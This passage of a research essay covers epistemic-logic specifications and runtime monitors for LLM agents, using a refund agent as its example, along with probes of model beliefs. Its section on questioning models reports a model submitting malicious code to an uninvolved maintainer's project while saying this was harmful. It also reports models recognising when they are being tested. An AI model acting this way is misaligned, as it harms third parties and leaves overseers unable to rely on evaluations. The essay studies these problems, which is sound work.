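| Where the parcel is | in the warehouse | in transit |
| Customer's message | "it arrived" | "it arrived" |
| Result of the eligibility lookup | "eligible" | "eligible" |
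| What *a* does | pays | pays |

The two traces are identical because the parcel's location doesn't appear in them. An auditor who examines run 1 and also obtains the warehouse's record, which shows that the parcel had arrived, can confirm that r ∧ e was true when *a* paid. But *a* did not know this, because run 2 looks the same to *a* and r is false there. If the shop's website let customers send this message only after the warehouse had scanned the parcel, run 2 would be impossible and *a* would have known r in run 1, even though the trace of run 1 would be the same.

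A *trace property* is one that each run has or lacks on its own, while a *hyperproperty* is a property of a whole set of runs. Epistemic logics define hyperproperties, according to *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013), because they relate several possible runs. Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties*, express "*a* knows φ whenever φ is true" as:

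∀π ∀π′ (φ[π] → (π ~_a π′ → φ[π′]))

π and π′ range over the possible runs, and π ~_a π′ means that *a* cannot tell them apart. Similarly, the refund rule requires that whenever *a* pays in π, r ∧ e must be true at that point in every π′ that looks the same to *a*.

An auditor with many recorded runs can use such a formula to find violations. If the auditor has runs 1 and 2 and the warehouse's records, these prove that *a* paid without knowing r, since one counterexample is enough, as *Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2023) points out. But recorded runs can never confirm that *a* knew something, because the next run might be a counterexample. If every customer so far has told the truth, the files contain no run like run 2, and *a* appears to gain knowledge from a customer's word.

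Rules that require ignorance are even harder to check. Suppose *a* must never learn whether the fraud team has flagged a customer. Every run must then have a counterpart that looks the same to *a* but has the opposite flag status. Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) prove in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* that no finite set of recorded runs can confirm or refute a rule of this form. The recorded runs can't refute the rule because a missing counterpart may still turn up, and they can't confirm it because a later run may have no counterpart.

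### Fixing the possible runs in advance

Giving the monitor a description of the possible runs avoids this problem. Stucki and colleagues call this gray-box monitoring, whereas a black-box monitor has only the rule and the observed runs. For the refund agent, the initial epistemic model and the event models provide the description. The monitor doesn't have to list the runs, because it updates the epistemic model after each event and can check the rule about many runs on the current worlds.

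Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes monitors of this kind. The verdict is "true" if the observer knows that the property holds, "false" if it knows that it doesn't, and "?" otherwise. Applied to r ∧ e in the run above, with the customer's message as a soft update, this gives:

| Event in the trace | Worlds *a* considers possible | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | 11, 10, 01, 00 | ? |
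| "it arrived" | 11, 10, 01, 00 | ? |
| "eligible" | 11, 01 | ? |
| *a* requests the payment | 11, 01 | ? |

The guard permits a payment only if the verdict is "true", so it blocks run 1 as well as run 2, even though the payment in run 1 would have been correct.

The verdicts depend on which runs the designer's description includes. If it includes runs that cannot happen, *a* knows less according to the specification, and the guard blocks some justified payments. If it leaves out runs that can happen, such as one where the warehouse tool is wrong, the guard may permit payments it should block. A designer who is unsure whether a run can happen should therefore include it. The designer should leave such a run out when checking the rule about the fraud flag, because an extra run can hide a leak.

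A designer can also work out in advance whether a monitor would eventually detect a particular failure. Bollig calls a system diagnosable if the observer always eventually knows that the failure has occurred whenever it does. Suppose a shop has no guard, and its monitor observes only payments and warehouse scans. The failure is a refund paid before the parcel arrived. If every parcel arrives eventually and the warehouse scans each one on arrival, a scan after the payment reveals the failure, though perhaps much later. If the warehouse misses some scans, the monitor may never detect the failure, because an unscanned parcel could have arrived before or after the payment.

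What *a* knows matters even if the shop cares only that r ∧ e is true when it pays. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) proves that if an agent's local state determines whether it acts, and it never acts unless a fact is true, then it must know that fact when it acts. For example, a cash machine that pays out only to customers with good credit must know that the customer's credit is good. Otherwise, the machine's local state would be the same in some run where the credit is bad, and it would pay out there too.

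A language model's choices are partly random, so *a*'s context does not determine whether it pays. But the contexts in runs 1 and 2 are identical, so if *a* might pay in one, it might pay in the other. To rule out wrong payments, some component must know r ∧ e, whether that is *a*, the program that applies the guard, or a payment service that reads the records itself.

### Barke and Murali's proposal

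In their October 2026 essay, Barke and Murali suggest dynamic epistemic logic for one kind of rule about agents. They treat a run as a log of events and a specification as a formula that a program evaluates on the log. Three of their specifications concern knowledge and belief:

- *Grounded belief:* an agent may act on a belief only if the belief follows from what the agent has observed, including its context, its memory and tool outputs.
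- *Revision consistency:* an agent must not act on a belief once later evidence in the same trace has contradicted it.
- *Coordination:* two agents must not jointly commit to a plan unless each knows the plan and each knows that the other knows it.

In a table in their essay, Barke and Murali match example rules with logics and mark each rule as already common in work on agent reliability, a natural extension of that work, or speculative. Dynamic epistemic logic appears once, for the rule that an agent drops a belief after seeing evidence against it. They mark this rule as speculative, along with the rule that cooperating agents have mutual knowledge of a shared plan. They found most of the rules about permissions and the order of events in existing work. The essay is a research agenda and does not formally define or test the belief rules.

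The grounded-belief rule corresponds to the guard K_a(r ∧ e), if "follows from" means truth in every world *a* considers possible. The revision rule is harder to formalise because contradictory evidence leaves no worlds under hard updates, so the designer needs soft updates or events that change facts. The essay's text forbids *acting* on a contradicted belief, which a monitor can detect in the log, but the table forbids *holding* one, which need not produce any event.

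The coordination rule requires only two levels of knowledge, so the agents can satisfy it even over an unreliable channel, once *a*'s plan and *b*'s acknowledgement have both arrived. A program that sees both agents' messages could then let them commit. If *b* had to apply the rule itself, it would need a third message confirming that its acknowledgement had arrived.

Barke and Murali also propose running checks before an agent starts. In one example, the prompt tells an agent to issue refunds, but none of the agent's tools shows whether the return has arrived. In epistemic terms, no sequence of tool results could make K_a r true, so the guard would block every refund.

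Barke and Murali warn that one run can produce several logs with different verdicts. For example, a rule might forbid agents from acquiring a resource twice without a release in between. If an agent acquires a file and then delegates work on it to a sub-agent, the log might record the first agent's release either before the sub-agent starts or after it finishes. Only one of these logs satisfies the rule. They conclude that designers must carefully define how a run becomes a log and treat that step as a formal object in its own right.

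The refund guard has the same problem. Suppose *a* already knows e and calls the warehouse tool and the payment tool at the same time. The warehouse tool returns "arrived" before the money moves. If the log records the payment at the time of *a*'s request, *a* did not yet know r, and the payment violates the rule. If the log records it at the time of the transfer, K_a(r ∧ e) already holds and the payment conforms. The request time is the better choice, because *a* decided to pay based on what it knew then.

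A log also omits anything it has no event for. In another of Barke and Murali's examples, an agent reads an email, leaks a password and then replies. If the log records only reading and sending email, the run looks correct. They suggest permitting only listed actions, so that any other action counts as a violation.

### Monitors that record facts

Their example of a monitor for refunds has no possible worlds. An agent looks up an order, and the monitor records that the customer has logged in, the order exists and the customer has not yet shipped the return. When the agent tries to issue a refund, the monitor blocks it because the return's status must be "received". The agent then asks for confirmation of the return. The monitor also records the source of each fact and which required steps are missing.

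Other systems use similar lists. In *SecureGARD* (2026), only structured tool results, never the language model's own claims, can establish a fact, and an action can invalidate one. If a required fact is missing but the agent could still obtain it, the action has to wait. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes an agent that responds to computer incidents, with a monitor for six operations such as destructive repairs. There too, the application, not the language model, supplies the facts that matter for safety.

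Most defences in use are simpler still and inspect one call at a time, according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They can block payments above a limit, for example, but can miss a harmful sequence of calls that are each acceptable on their own.

For one agent and plain facts, a list of settled facts often gives the same answers as an epistemic model. If every result settles one fact, *a* knows r ∧ e exactly when both facts are on the list. The list can miss something the agent knows when a result rules out a combination of facts without settling any one of them. Suppose a customer returns two parcels, the carrier reports that at least one has arrived, and the warehouse reports that the first has not. Together these results imply that the second has arrived, but neither result alone adds that fact to the list.

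A list of received facts also misses what one agent can infer from another's behaviour. Suppose *a* asks a manager for approval only if the fraud team has flagged the customer. If *b* knows this policy and sees the request, it can infer the flag, although no message mentions one. The leak shows up in an epistemic model because the flag is set in every possible run that contains such a request.

### Changes between the lookup and the action

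A monitor that records when the agent read a fact needs a rule for what to do if something has changed since. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared three guards on 16 kinds of infrastructure operation in a PostgreSQL database. They paired changes that made an action unsafe with harmless changes.

| The guard blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block |
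|---|---|
| anything has changed | 100% |
| the record that the agent read has changed | 80% |
| the action's safety conditions no longer hold | 0% |

All three guards stopped every unsafe action when the designer had listed the danger. In the refund case, the second guard would block a payment because someone had added a note to the order. In the conceptual paper *Epi-Logic*, Wetzk (2026) similarly argues that elapsed time alone does not invalidate what an agent knows. The third guard relied on its list of conditions and missed all five further hazards that the list did not cover.

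The second guard compares version numbers. It let no unsafe actions through when the program used its own record of the version the agent had read, but 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe action when the language model supplied the number. One small language model, Phi-4-mini, gave a number different from the one in its context in 43.7% of its proposals. These results are a good reason to base specified knowledge on the trace rather than on the agent's account of what it has read.

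*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) checks a coding agent's tool calls against the real environment instead of a list of established facts. It extracts the assumptions behind a call and tests them before the call runs. Before an agent runs `reproduce.py`, for example, it checks that the file exists. In a test on 2,508 actions, 94% of its warnings were correct and it caught 72% of the invalid calls, with a median time of 1.5 milliseconds. Three language models used as judges were less accurate and took about 15 to 18 seconds. Most of StateMirror's misses came from failing to extract the relevant assumption, not from testing one wrongly.

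Like the exchange tool in τ-bench, StateMirror accepts a value that the agent guessed correctly. This is harmless for a file path, because the call works whether the agent knew the path or guessed it.

Some errors leave nothing unusual in the log. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that reads only the agent's existing records. It raised an alarm in 3.2% of 374 runs with a corrupted but well-formed tool call, about as often as on the same tasks without the corruption (3.5%). The monitor also cannot detect an agent that invents a result without calling a tool. An epistemic specification can help here, because K_a r is false if the trace contains no source for r. But the specification would not catch a lookup of the wrong order unless the interpreter compared the order numbers.

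### When nested knowledge is needed

Separate lists of what *a* and *b* have learned do not show what each knows about the other. Suppose again that *b* may pay only if it knows that *a* has checked on the parcel. The designer could add "*b* saw *a*'s lookup" as an ordinary fact. That works for one fixed rule, but each further level of knowledge needs another fact, and the designer must specify how every message changes it. Product update calculates these changes from who can observe which events.

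*On Epistemic Properties in Discrete-Event Systems* (2024) uses a double-estimator to track one observer's estimate of what another observer knows. A shop needs something similar if *b* relies on checks that *a* makes, or if *a* has to decide whether *b* still needs a message. If both agents read everything from one shared log at the same moment, nested rules add nothing, because whatever one learns from the log is common knowledge.

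Common knowledge is especially difficult to monitor from recorded runs. To check what one agent knows, a monitor compares pairs of runs. To check common knowledge, it needs a larger set, built by adding every run that either agent cannot distinguish from one already in the set. Beutner and colleagues prove that the problem of monitoring rules about such sets is undecidable in general when runs arrive one after another, though they give a method for an important class of these rules. A program that maintains a finite epistemic model during the run avoids this problem because it only has to follow the links between the worlds currently in the model.

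### The dispute over agent communication languages

Researchers had a similar problem in the 1990s. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), formed in 1996, developed a standard language so that agents from different makers could exchange messages. FIPA defined each message's meaning partly by the sender's mental state. For example, an agent that sends an "inform" message must believe what the message says.

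In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Wooldridge (1998) examined how an independent observer could tell whether an agent conforms to such a definition. This was impossible for FIPA's language because nobody knew how to attribute beliefs and intentions of that kind to programs, as Wooldridge (1999) explains in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*.

Munindar Singh made a similar objection in 1998, using the example of an agent that reports rain. If an agent believes it is raining only when a data structure called "beliefs" contains the entry "raining", most practical agents have no beliefs. Without such a criterion, designers can claim whatever they like about an agent's beliefs, and compliance depends on how they document the program rather than how it behaves.

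Singh proposed defining messages by public commitments instead. A seller's agent might commit to honour a price quote if the buyer replies within a certain time. Anyone who can see the messages can check whether the agent keeps that commitment, without access to its code. Singh, Rao and Georgeff, in *Formal Methods in DAI*, add that agents cannot attain mutual belief when communication is unreliable. They report a suggestion that social concepts such as commitments might achieve the same effect more directly.

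Wooldridge's reply in 1999 kept the reference to knowledge but made it testable. In his proposed language, an agent may send "inform φ" only if it knows φ, and its knowledge depends on the state of its program. In one example, a program adds 1 to x until x exceeds 6, then tells another agent that x > 6. Because a program knows the values of its own variables, a proof from the code can show that it knows x > 6 when it sends the message.

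Later work automated such checks. *Model Checking for ACL Compliance Verification* (Huget and Wooldridge, 2004) used model checking for them. Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006) presented MABLE, a programming language in which an agent's mental state consists of explicit data structures that a model checker can examine.

A language model has no such data structures, and nobody can tell by inspecting its weights what it will send, whereas Wooldridge could tell from the code. His definition of knowledge still applies, because specified knowledge depends only on the trace and the specification. An independent observer can therefore compute whether *a* knew r when it told *b* that the return had arrived. This tests whether *a* had sufficient grounds for the statement, not whether *a* believed it.

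A test based on commitments can give a different result. Suppose that *a* guarantees, by sending this message, that the parcel is in the warehouse.

| What happened before the message | Did *a* know r? | Did *a* keep its commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| *a* guessed, and the parcel had arrived | no | yes |
| the warehouse tool wrongly returned "arrived" | yes, if the specification uses hard updates | no |

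The commitment is easier to check because it requires only the message and the parcel's true location, not a description of other possible runs. It could also settle who pays for a mistake. But a shop that wants to catch an agent's guesses before one turns out wrong needs the test based on knowledge.

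## Checking what the language model itself holds

The checks so far compare the specification with the trace, so they show whether *a* had grounds for what it said or did, but not whether the language model took in a particular result, such as the warehouse's "in transit". A designer can try to find out by questioning the language model or reading its activations.

### Asking after each event

Suppose the shop asks *a* to find out whether the return has arrived and to make sure that the payments agent knows too, without sending unnecessary messages. After each event, the program computes the right answers from the epistemic model. The right answer to "Is φ true?" is "yes" if K_a φ holds, "no" if K_a ¬φ holds, and "can't tell" otherwise. The program also records what *a* does next.

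| Latest event | Has the return arrived? | Does *b* know whether it has? | Does *b* know that you have found out? | Right next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | can't tell | no | no | call the warehouse tool |
| the customer tells *a* "it arrived" | can't tell | no | no | call the warehouse tool |
| *a* reads "in transit", and *b* sees only the call | no | no | yes | tell *b* |
| *a* posts the result in a log that both read | no | yes | yes | none |

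An agent that answers "yes" to the first question after the customer's message has treated a claim as an established fact.

A language model that always answered "no" would get seven of the twelve questions right, so the designer should also run the test in pairs. In the second run of a pair, *b* cannot see the call but knows that *a* may have looked. The warehouse tool returns the same text to *a*, but the right answer about whether *b* knows that *a* has found out changes from "yes" to "no". A language model that gives the same answer in both runs is not keeping track of who saw what.

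Each question should go to a separate copy of the conversation. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses this method to test whether a language model keeps to a target it has selected. After each turn, the researchers copy the dialogue, ask about the target in the copy, and continue the original without the question. This is easy with an agent like Codex, whose program already resends the whole history with each query.

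The paper also defines a drift rate, the number of times the target changes divided by the number of turns. Some changes in the refund case are correct, so the designer should count the changes that the specification does not require and the required changes that do not happen.

### What the answers can hide

Asking *a* in a copy of the conversation whether *b* knows about the parcel leaves the original run unaffected, but the question may prompt *a* to consider *b*'s information for the first time. A correct answer then shows that *a* can work out what *b* knows when asked, but not that it had done so before it acted.

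A question can also reveal a fact. "Does the payments agent know that the return has not arrived?" presupposes ¬r, so an agent that trusts the question learns ¬r from it. Asking whether *b* knows *whether* the return has arrived avoids this.

A language model that answers questions well may still act badly. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project of a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. The researchers returned to the moment before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary in the language model's context, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the test. They then questioned the language model, and separately let it continue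 the task with simulated tools.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. Six of the seven language models tested often attacked in situations where they answered that this would harm real people, so they would have passed a check based only on questions.

The gap depended on the question's wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three language models. That question is more like "has the return arrived?" than a question about harm is, so the gap may be smaller for plain facts. The refund test should still include actions, because the shop loses money when the agent makes a payment, not when it answers a question.

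Wording can also make a language model look less informed than it is. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Questions that worked well for one language model could perform near chance on another, so the researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions for each language model. A designer could likewise use some runs to choose the wording of the refund questions and score the language model on others.

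The same study shows that language models can often recognise a test. Given one random test transcript and one random non-test transcript, they would rate the test as more test-like in 76% to 89% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

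An agent that suspects a test may behave better than usual, so its score may be a poor guide to its behaviour in the shop. Suspicion can also change which answers are right. Järviniemi and colleagues ran simulated exercises in which GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning, in 89% of runs, that its tool results were fabricated. If *a* suspects that "in transit" is made up, "can't tell" is a reasonable answer, but the program would mark it wrong because the epistemic model contains no world in which the tool's results are fabricated. Copying real runs would at least make the history genuine, though the added question might still look like a test.

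### Scoring each stated belief

The refund test checks answers that the language model gives on request. Wu and colleagues, whose event models track who saw the chocolate move, have small language models write down a belief after every sentence of a story, such as "Mary thinks John thinks the chocolate is in the drawer". They then use a second language model to rate each of these steps. Their method works as follows:

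1. A script generates 20,000 examples, each a story with a question about it. A simulator based on event models computes the correct belief after each sentence.
2. GPT-4o-mini answers the same questions step by step, with a mix of right and wrong steps.
3. The simulator's beliefs provide a label for each step, correct or incorrect.
4. A version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters learns from these labels to score steps.
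5. A small language model writes up to 1,024 chains of beliefs for a new question. The scorer rates every step, and the program combines the ratings into one score for each chain.

In the simplest version, the program selects the chain with the highest score. For the results below, it added up the scores of all chains that ended in the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a single chain, then the percentage with the scorer. Questions at depth 0 are about where an object really is, those at depth 1 are about what one character believes, and those at depth 4 involve four nested beliefs.

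| Depth | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.2-3B | Llama3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 78.0 → 82.5 | 69.2 → 80.0 | 68.2 → 85.0 | 41.5 → 46.2 |
| 1 | 79.8 → 85.0 | 59.7 → 65.0 | 52.0 → 72.5 | 52.0 → 80.0 | 40.0 → 53.8 |
| 2 | 79.3 → 90.0 | 45.2 → 55.0 | 35.0 → 47.5 | 43.2 → 82.5 | 28.5 → 61.5 |
| 3 | 70.2 → 82.5 | 47.0 → 62.5 | 31.5 → 52.5 | 37.0 → 82.5 | 41.5 → 84.6 |
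| 4 | 46.0 → 65.0 | 47.8 → 57.5 | 34.0 → 47.5 | 36.8 → 75.0 | 29.2 → 58.3 |

Choosing the most common answer among the chains did not improve accuracy, so the gains come from the scorer. Their exact size is less certain, because Wu and colleagues used whichever of four ways of combining the ratings worked best, and a designer would have to pick one in advance. There may also have been as few as 40 questions per depth, since every figure with the scorer is a multiple of 2.5% for four of the five language models.

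The scorer also helped on most of a set of stories written by people, raising Qwen3-8B's average from 84.8% to 88.8%. But it sometimes lowered accuracy. Qwen3-0.6B fell from 14.5% to 12.5% on that set's questions about false beliefs. In another version, the program used the scorer to choose among partial chains as the language model wrote them. This raised Qwen3-8B's average on the generated stories from 60.4% to 87.0%, but lowered its accuracy at depth 0 from 96.5% to 80.0%.

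The scorer, which Wu and colleagues call a verifier, is a language model that learned from examples. It estimates how likely a step is to be correct and can be wrong about any step, whereas the simulator computes its labels exactly. Wu and colleagues measured how often the final answers were right, but not how often the scorer judged a step correctly. Even with the scorer's help, Qwen3-4B answered 35% of the questions at depth 4 incorrectly.

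The labels are exact only under the rules of the stories. In the worked example that the language models receive, a public claim changes what Owen thinks Liam believes, but not what Owen thinks Liam thinks Chloe believes. A public announcement in the logic would change beliefs at every level. A shop whose agents follow different rules for messages would need new labels and a newly trained scorer.

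If the refund agent's interpreter has already turned each event into a formal update, the program can compare each belief that *a* writes down directly with the epistemic model, so the designer may not need a scorer. A learned scorer is more useful when nobody has written event models for the messages. Both checks cover only what *a* writes, and *a* may write the right value in its reasoning and then act on a wrong one.

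### Reading the activations

A *probe* is a small program, separate from the language model, that tries to recover a piece of information from its activations. To build one for truth, a researcher feeds the language model many sentences known to be true or false and records the activations at one of its layers. For each sentence this gives a list x of thousands of numbers. The simplest kind of probe then learns a weight for each number and computes a score

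s(x) = w · x + c,

where w is the list of weights and c is a constant. It chooses them so that true sentences tend to score above zero and false ones below. For the refund agent, the program would add "the return has arrived" to a copy of the context after each event and read off the score.

The sign of the probe's score can separate only two cases, but the specification includes a third, in which *a* does not know. A score near zero might indicate this, but a probe trained only on settled facts has had no examples of it. The designer would also need to train the probe on examples in which the context leaves the answer open.

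*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | An example from the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right on questions where the language model should have true beliefs. | "The return has arrived" reads as false after the warehouse result. |
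| Coherence | The readings are roughly consistent, including across rephrasings and logical combinations. | If "arrived and eligible" reads as true, so does "arrived". |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works across subjects. | A probe trained on facts about cities also works for parcels. |
| Use | The language model uses the representation as a belief when producing its output. | Changing the reading for r changes whether *a* requests a refund. |

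Accuracy alone is not enough because other properties can coincide with truth in the training examples. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined a probe that was right about more than 80% of common facts. After they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. That would be a serious fault here because *a* has to learn a negation, ¬r. A probe might also respond to whether someone in the conversation has *said* that the parcel arrived, so the test runs should include customers who are mistaken.

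A researcher can test whether a language model uses a representation by altering it and watching the output. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a language model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If the researcher shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that the representation guides its advice. Use is harder to test in general, because what a language model does with a belief also depends on its aims. For example, an agent that wanted to deceive the customer would also benefit from accurate beliefs.

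Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones but decided that reasonableness is much harder to test, because it is hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable for someone who has read most of the internet. In the refund case, the epistemic model determines which beliefs are reasonable. If the warehouse tool wrongly returns "arrived" and the specification treats this as a hard update, the reading should also be "arrived".

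### Whether the readings stay put

The four criteria apply at a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how beliefs should relate over time, which the logic specifies. For example, the result e should change the reading for "eligible" but not the reading for "arrived".

Recent experiments suggest that readings can shift for other reasons. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. They compared its scores for the right and wrong answers to each question, then repeated the comparison after each turn of a conversation. In one conversation, an AI described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. The researchers replayed this conversation to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as though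 Gemma had written the AI's part.

The readings still scored right answers about general facts as more factual than wrong ones, but they reversed for questions about chakras. Gemma's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The readings also reversed when Gemma itself took part in a conversation about whether it was conscious, not only when it was given borrowed text.

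Lampinen and colleagues think the probe's readings follow the role the language model is playing. When two AIs argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Stories that were clearly science fiction had much less effect. To make the probe robust to such changes in behaviour, the researchers had trained it partly on prompts telling Gemma to give opposite answers, but the readings still reversed.

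Every informative tool result should change a reading, so a changed reading is not in itself a fault. The designer has to separate those changes from shifts in role. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a suitable method. The researchers fit a probe at the first turn, keep it fixed, and follow the same questions after the user speaks again. They control the user's message to separate what the user is doing with it from the answer it mentions. For the refund agent, one version of a message could claim that the parcel has arrived, and another could ask *a* to imagine that it has. Only the first should make *a* more inclined to believe r, and neither should give it knowledge of r.

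A stable reading may still measure something other than belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. If so, a plausible false claim from a customer could get the same reading as a confirmed fact. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the results depend heavily on which layer the researcher reads and on whether the prompt tells the language model to assess correctness. So the question can affect the answer in probing too. Lampinen and colleagues likewise could not rule out that posing their questions shifted the readings.

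### Whether language models have beliefs

Some researchers doubt that a language model has any beliefs to measure. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Murray Shanahan and others argue that a basic language model only predicts the next word, so it does not really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Predicting text might likewise require a language model to represent which statements are true.

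This reply shows only that language models *could* have beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) offers evidence that they do, by examining whether a single underlying belief state could account for a model's various outputs. This description did not necessarily fit early language models, but highly capable ones were coherent enough that it predicted their behaviour well. The paper concedes that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

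*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that two common ways of debunking mental states in language models are not decisive, because they tend to be circular. It defends a modest view in which we can ascribe beliefs to a language model without assuming they are equivalent to human beliefs, as people already do with animals.

The sceptics can point to the experiments above. If a reading reverses when the language model changes roles, it may belong to the role rather than to the model. The mismatch between what Mythos 5 did and what it said is weaker evidence against belief. It acted as though the maintainer were a legitimate target and said the opposite when asked, and it is hard to name one belief that explains both. But people also do things they would condemn if asked, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. The questions about harm and scope also concerned more than plain facts,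 which further weakens this evidence.

If language models have no beliefs, specified knowledge is unaffected, so the program can still block a payment and flag a statement that *a* had no grounds to make. But rules about belief would have to be rewritten as rules about behaviour. Barke and Murali's grounded-belief rule, for example, would permit an action only if the agent's observations establish the required facts.

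If one belief guides both answers and actions, a right answer about the parcel is some evidence that *a* will act correctly in situations nobody has tested. Without such a belief, the shop would lose this reason to generalise from its tests, and the designer would have to test each kind of action or rely on the guard. The shop also could not tell a lie from a mistake, since a lie contradicts what the speaker believes. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, an existing test for lying called MASK is explicitly based on the assumption that language models have beliefs that researchers can elicit.

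A probe could still help find the cause of an error. If it reliably recovers "in transit" from the activations just before *a* requests a refund, the result had reached the language model. The designer should then look at how *a* chooses its actions instead of how the program delivers results. This diagnosis requires only that the information was present, whether or not it counts as a belief.

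## Systems that keep the agent's knowledge in a separate record

A designer can also keep what the agent knows in a separate record, without changing the language model's beliefs. An ordinary program updates the record after each event and checks the language model's proposed messages and actions against it. He, Hu and colleagues (2026) built and tested such a system in *Grounded Continuation*, using operators from dynamic epistemic logic. Nasiri and colleagues designed another that uses more of the logic, but have not yet tested it.

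### Claims, labels and links

In a long conversation, a language model may write a fluent reply that rests on something the participants have since withdrawn. The system that He and colleagues built is meant to catch such replies. Its interpreter, itself a language model, assigns each utterance one or more of eight operations and extracts the claims involved. Its engine, an ordinary program, applies the operations to a *dependency map*, which contains:

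- a plausibility model;
- the claims made so far, each labelled active, weakened, abandoned or resolved, and a list of which claims attack which others;
- each participant's public commitments;
- links from each claim to the claims it rests on.

| Operation | Example | Effect on the worlds | Effect on the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| observe | "The parcel has arrived." | hard update | adds an active claim |
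| hypothesise | "The carrier may have lost it." | soft update | adds an active claim with links to its supports |
| support | "The last scan was two weeks ago." | soft update | adds a link to the new evidence |
| undermine | "The carrier scanned it today." | soft update against the claim, or deletion of some worlds | weakens the claim |
| revise | "It isn't lost after all." | hard update with the claim's negation, if the speaker explicitly denies it | abandons the claim |
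| expand awareness | "The customer has asked for a chargeback." | splits each world in two | none |
| resolve | "We all agree that it is delayed." | hard update, if everyone agrees | marks the claim as resolved |
| question | "Where was the last scan?" | none | none |

To check a reply, the system starts from the claim in the map that the reply makes and follows its links. The reply is *grounded* if that claim and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly, are active or resolved. Suppose the refund agent writes "your refund is due", which links to "the parcel has arrived" and "the item is eligible". If someone has withdrawn "the parcel has arrived", the reply is ungrounded. A reply that matches no claim in the map is also ungrounded. Following the links takes time proportional to the size of the map and requires no call to a language model.

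### Withdrawing an observation

The engine can also answer retraction queries, which identify the claims that would be affected if someone withdrew a particular one. In one test conversation, a debugging session, three engineers look for the cause of failing logins and payments. Four of their claims form a chain.

| Claim | Content | Links that matter here |
|---|---|---|
| o5 | the login service rejects users' tokens as expired | none |
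| h3 | a token bug makes browsers retry, which triples the traffic | o5, h4 |
| h4 | the retries use up all the connections to Redis, a shared data store | h3 |
| h1 | without Redis, the payment service sends too many requests to Stripe, its payment provider | h4 |

To find out what depends on o5, the engine follows the links backwards:

1. It looks for claims with a link to o5 and finds h3.
2. It looks for claims with a link to h3 and finds h4.
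3. It looks for claims with a link to h4 and finds h1. It also finds h3 again, which is already on the list.
4. It finds no further claims and stops.

The answer is h3, h4 and h1. A query that stopped after one step would have returned only h3.

The full query returned exactly the right claims in all 64 cases from RECON, a benchmark of long investigation files, while the one-step query did so in 13. The researchers took the links from the benchmark, whose correct answers are exactly the steps reachable through those links. The perfect score therefore confirms that the program follows links correctly, but it does not test whether a system would find the right links in ordinary text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, make the same point about their own system, which also starts from links that annotators supplied. GPT-4o was also right in all 64 cases when it saw only the relevant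 chain.

The debugging example also shows a weakness in the links. The engineers first proposed h1 because of errors from Stripe and failed connections to Redis, before anyone connected it with the tokens. If o5 were wrong, those observations would still support h1, but h1 would fail the grounding check, which requires everything a claim rests on to still stand. Each new piece of support therefore gives a claim another way to fail. If "the parcel has arrived" has links to both the warehouse's report and the carrier's, it fails as soon as the carrier withdraws its report.

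Park and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistake. A designer could avoid it by storing the two reports as separate claims, each with its own links, and matching the agent's reply to whichever claim remains.

### What the benchmarks measured

He and colleagues mainly tested the dependency map as a source of evidence for answering questions. They compared three conditions. In the first, the language model read the conversation itself. In the second, a search program retrieved the passages most similar to the question. In the third, the language model read claims that the map listed as current.

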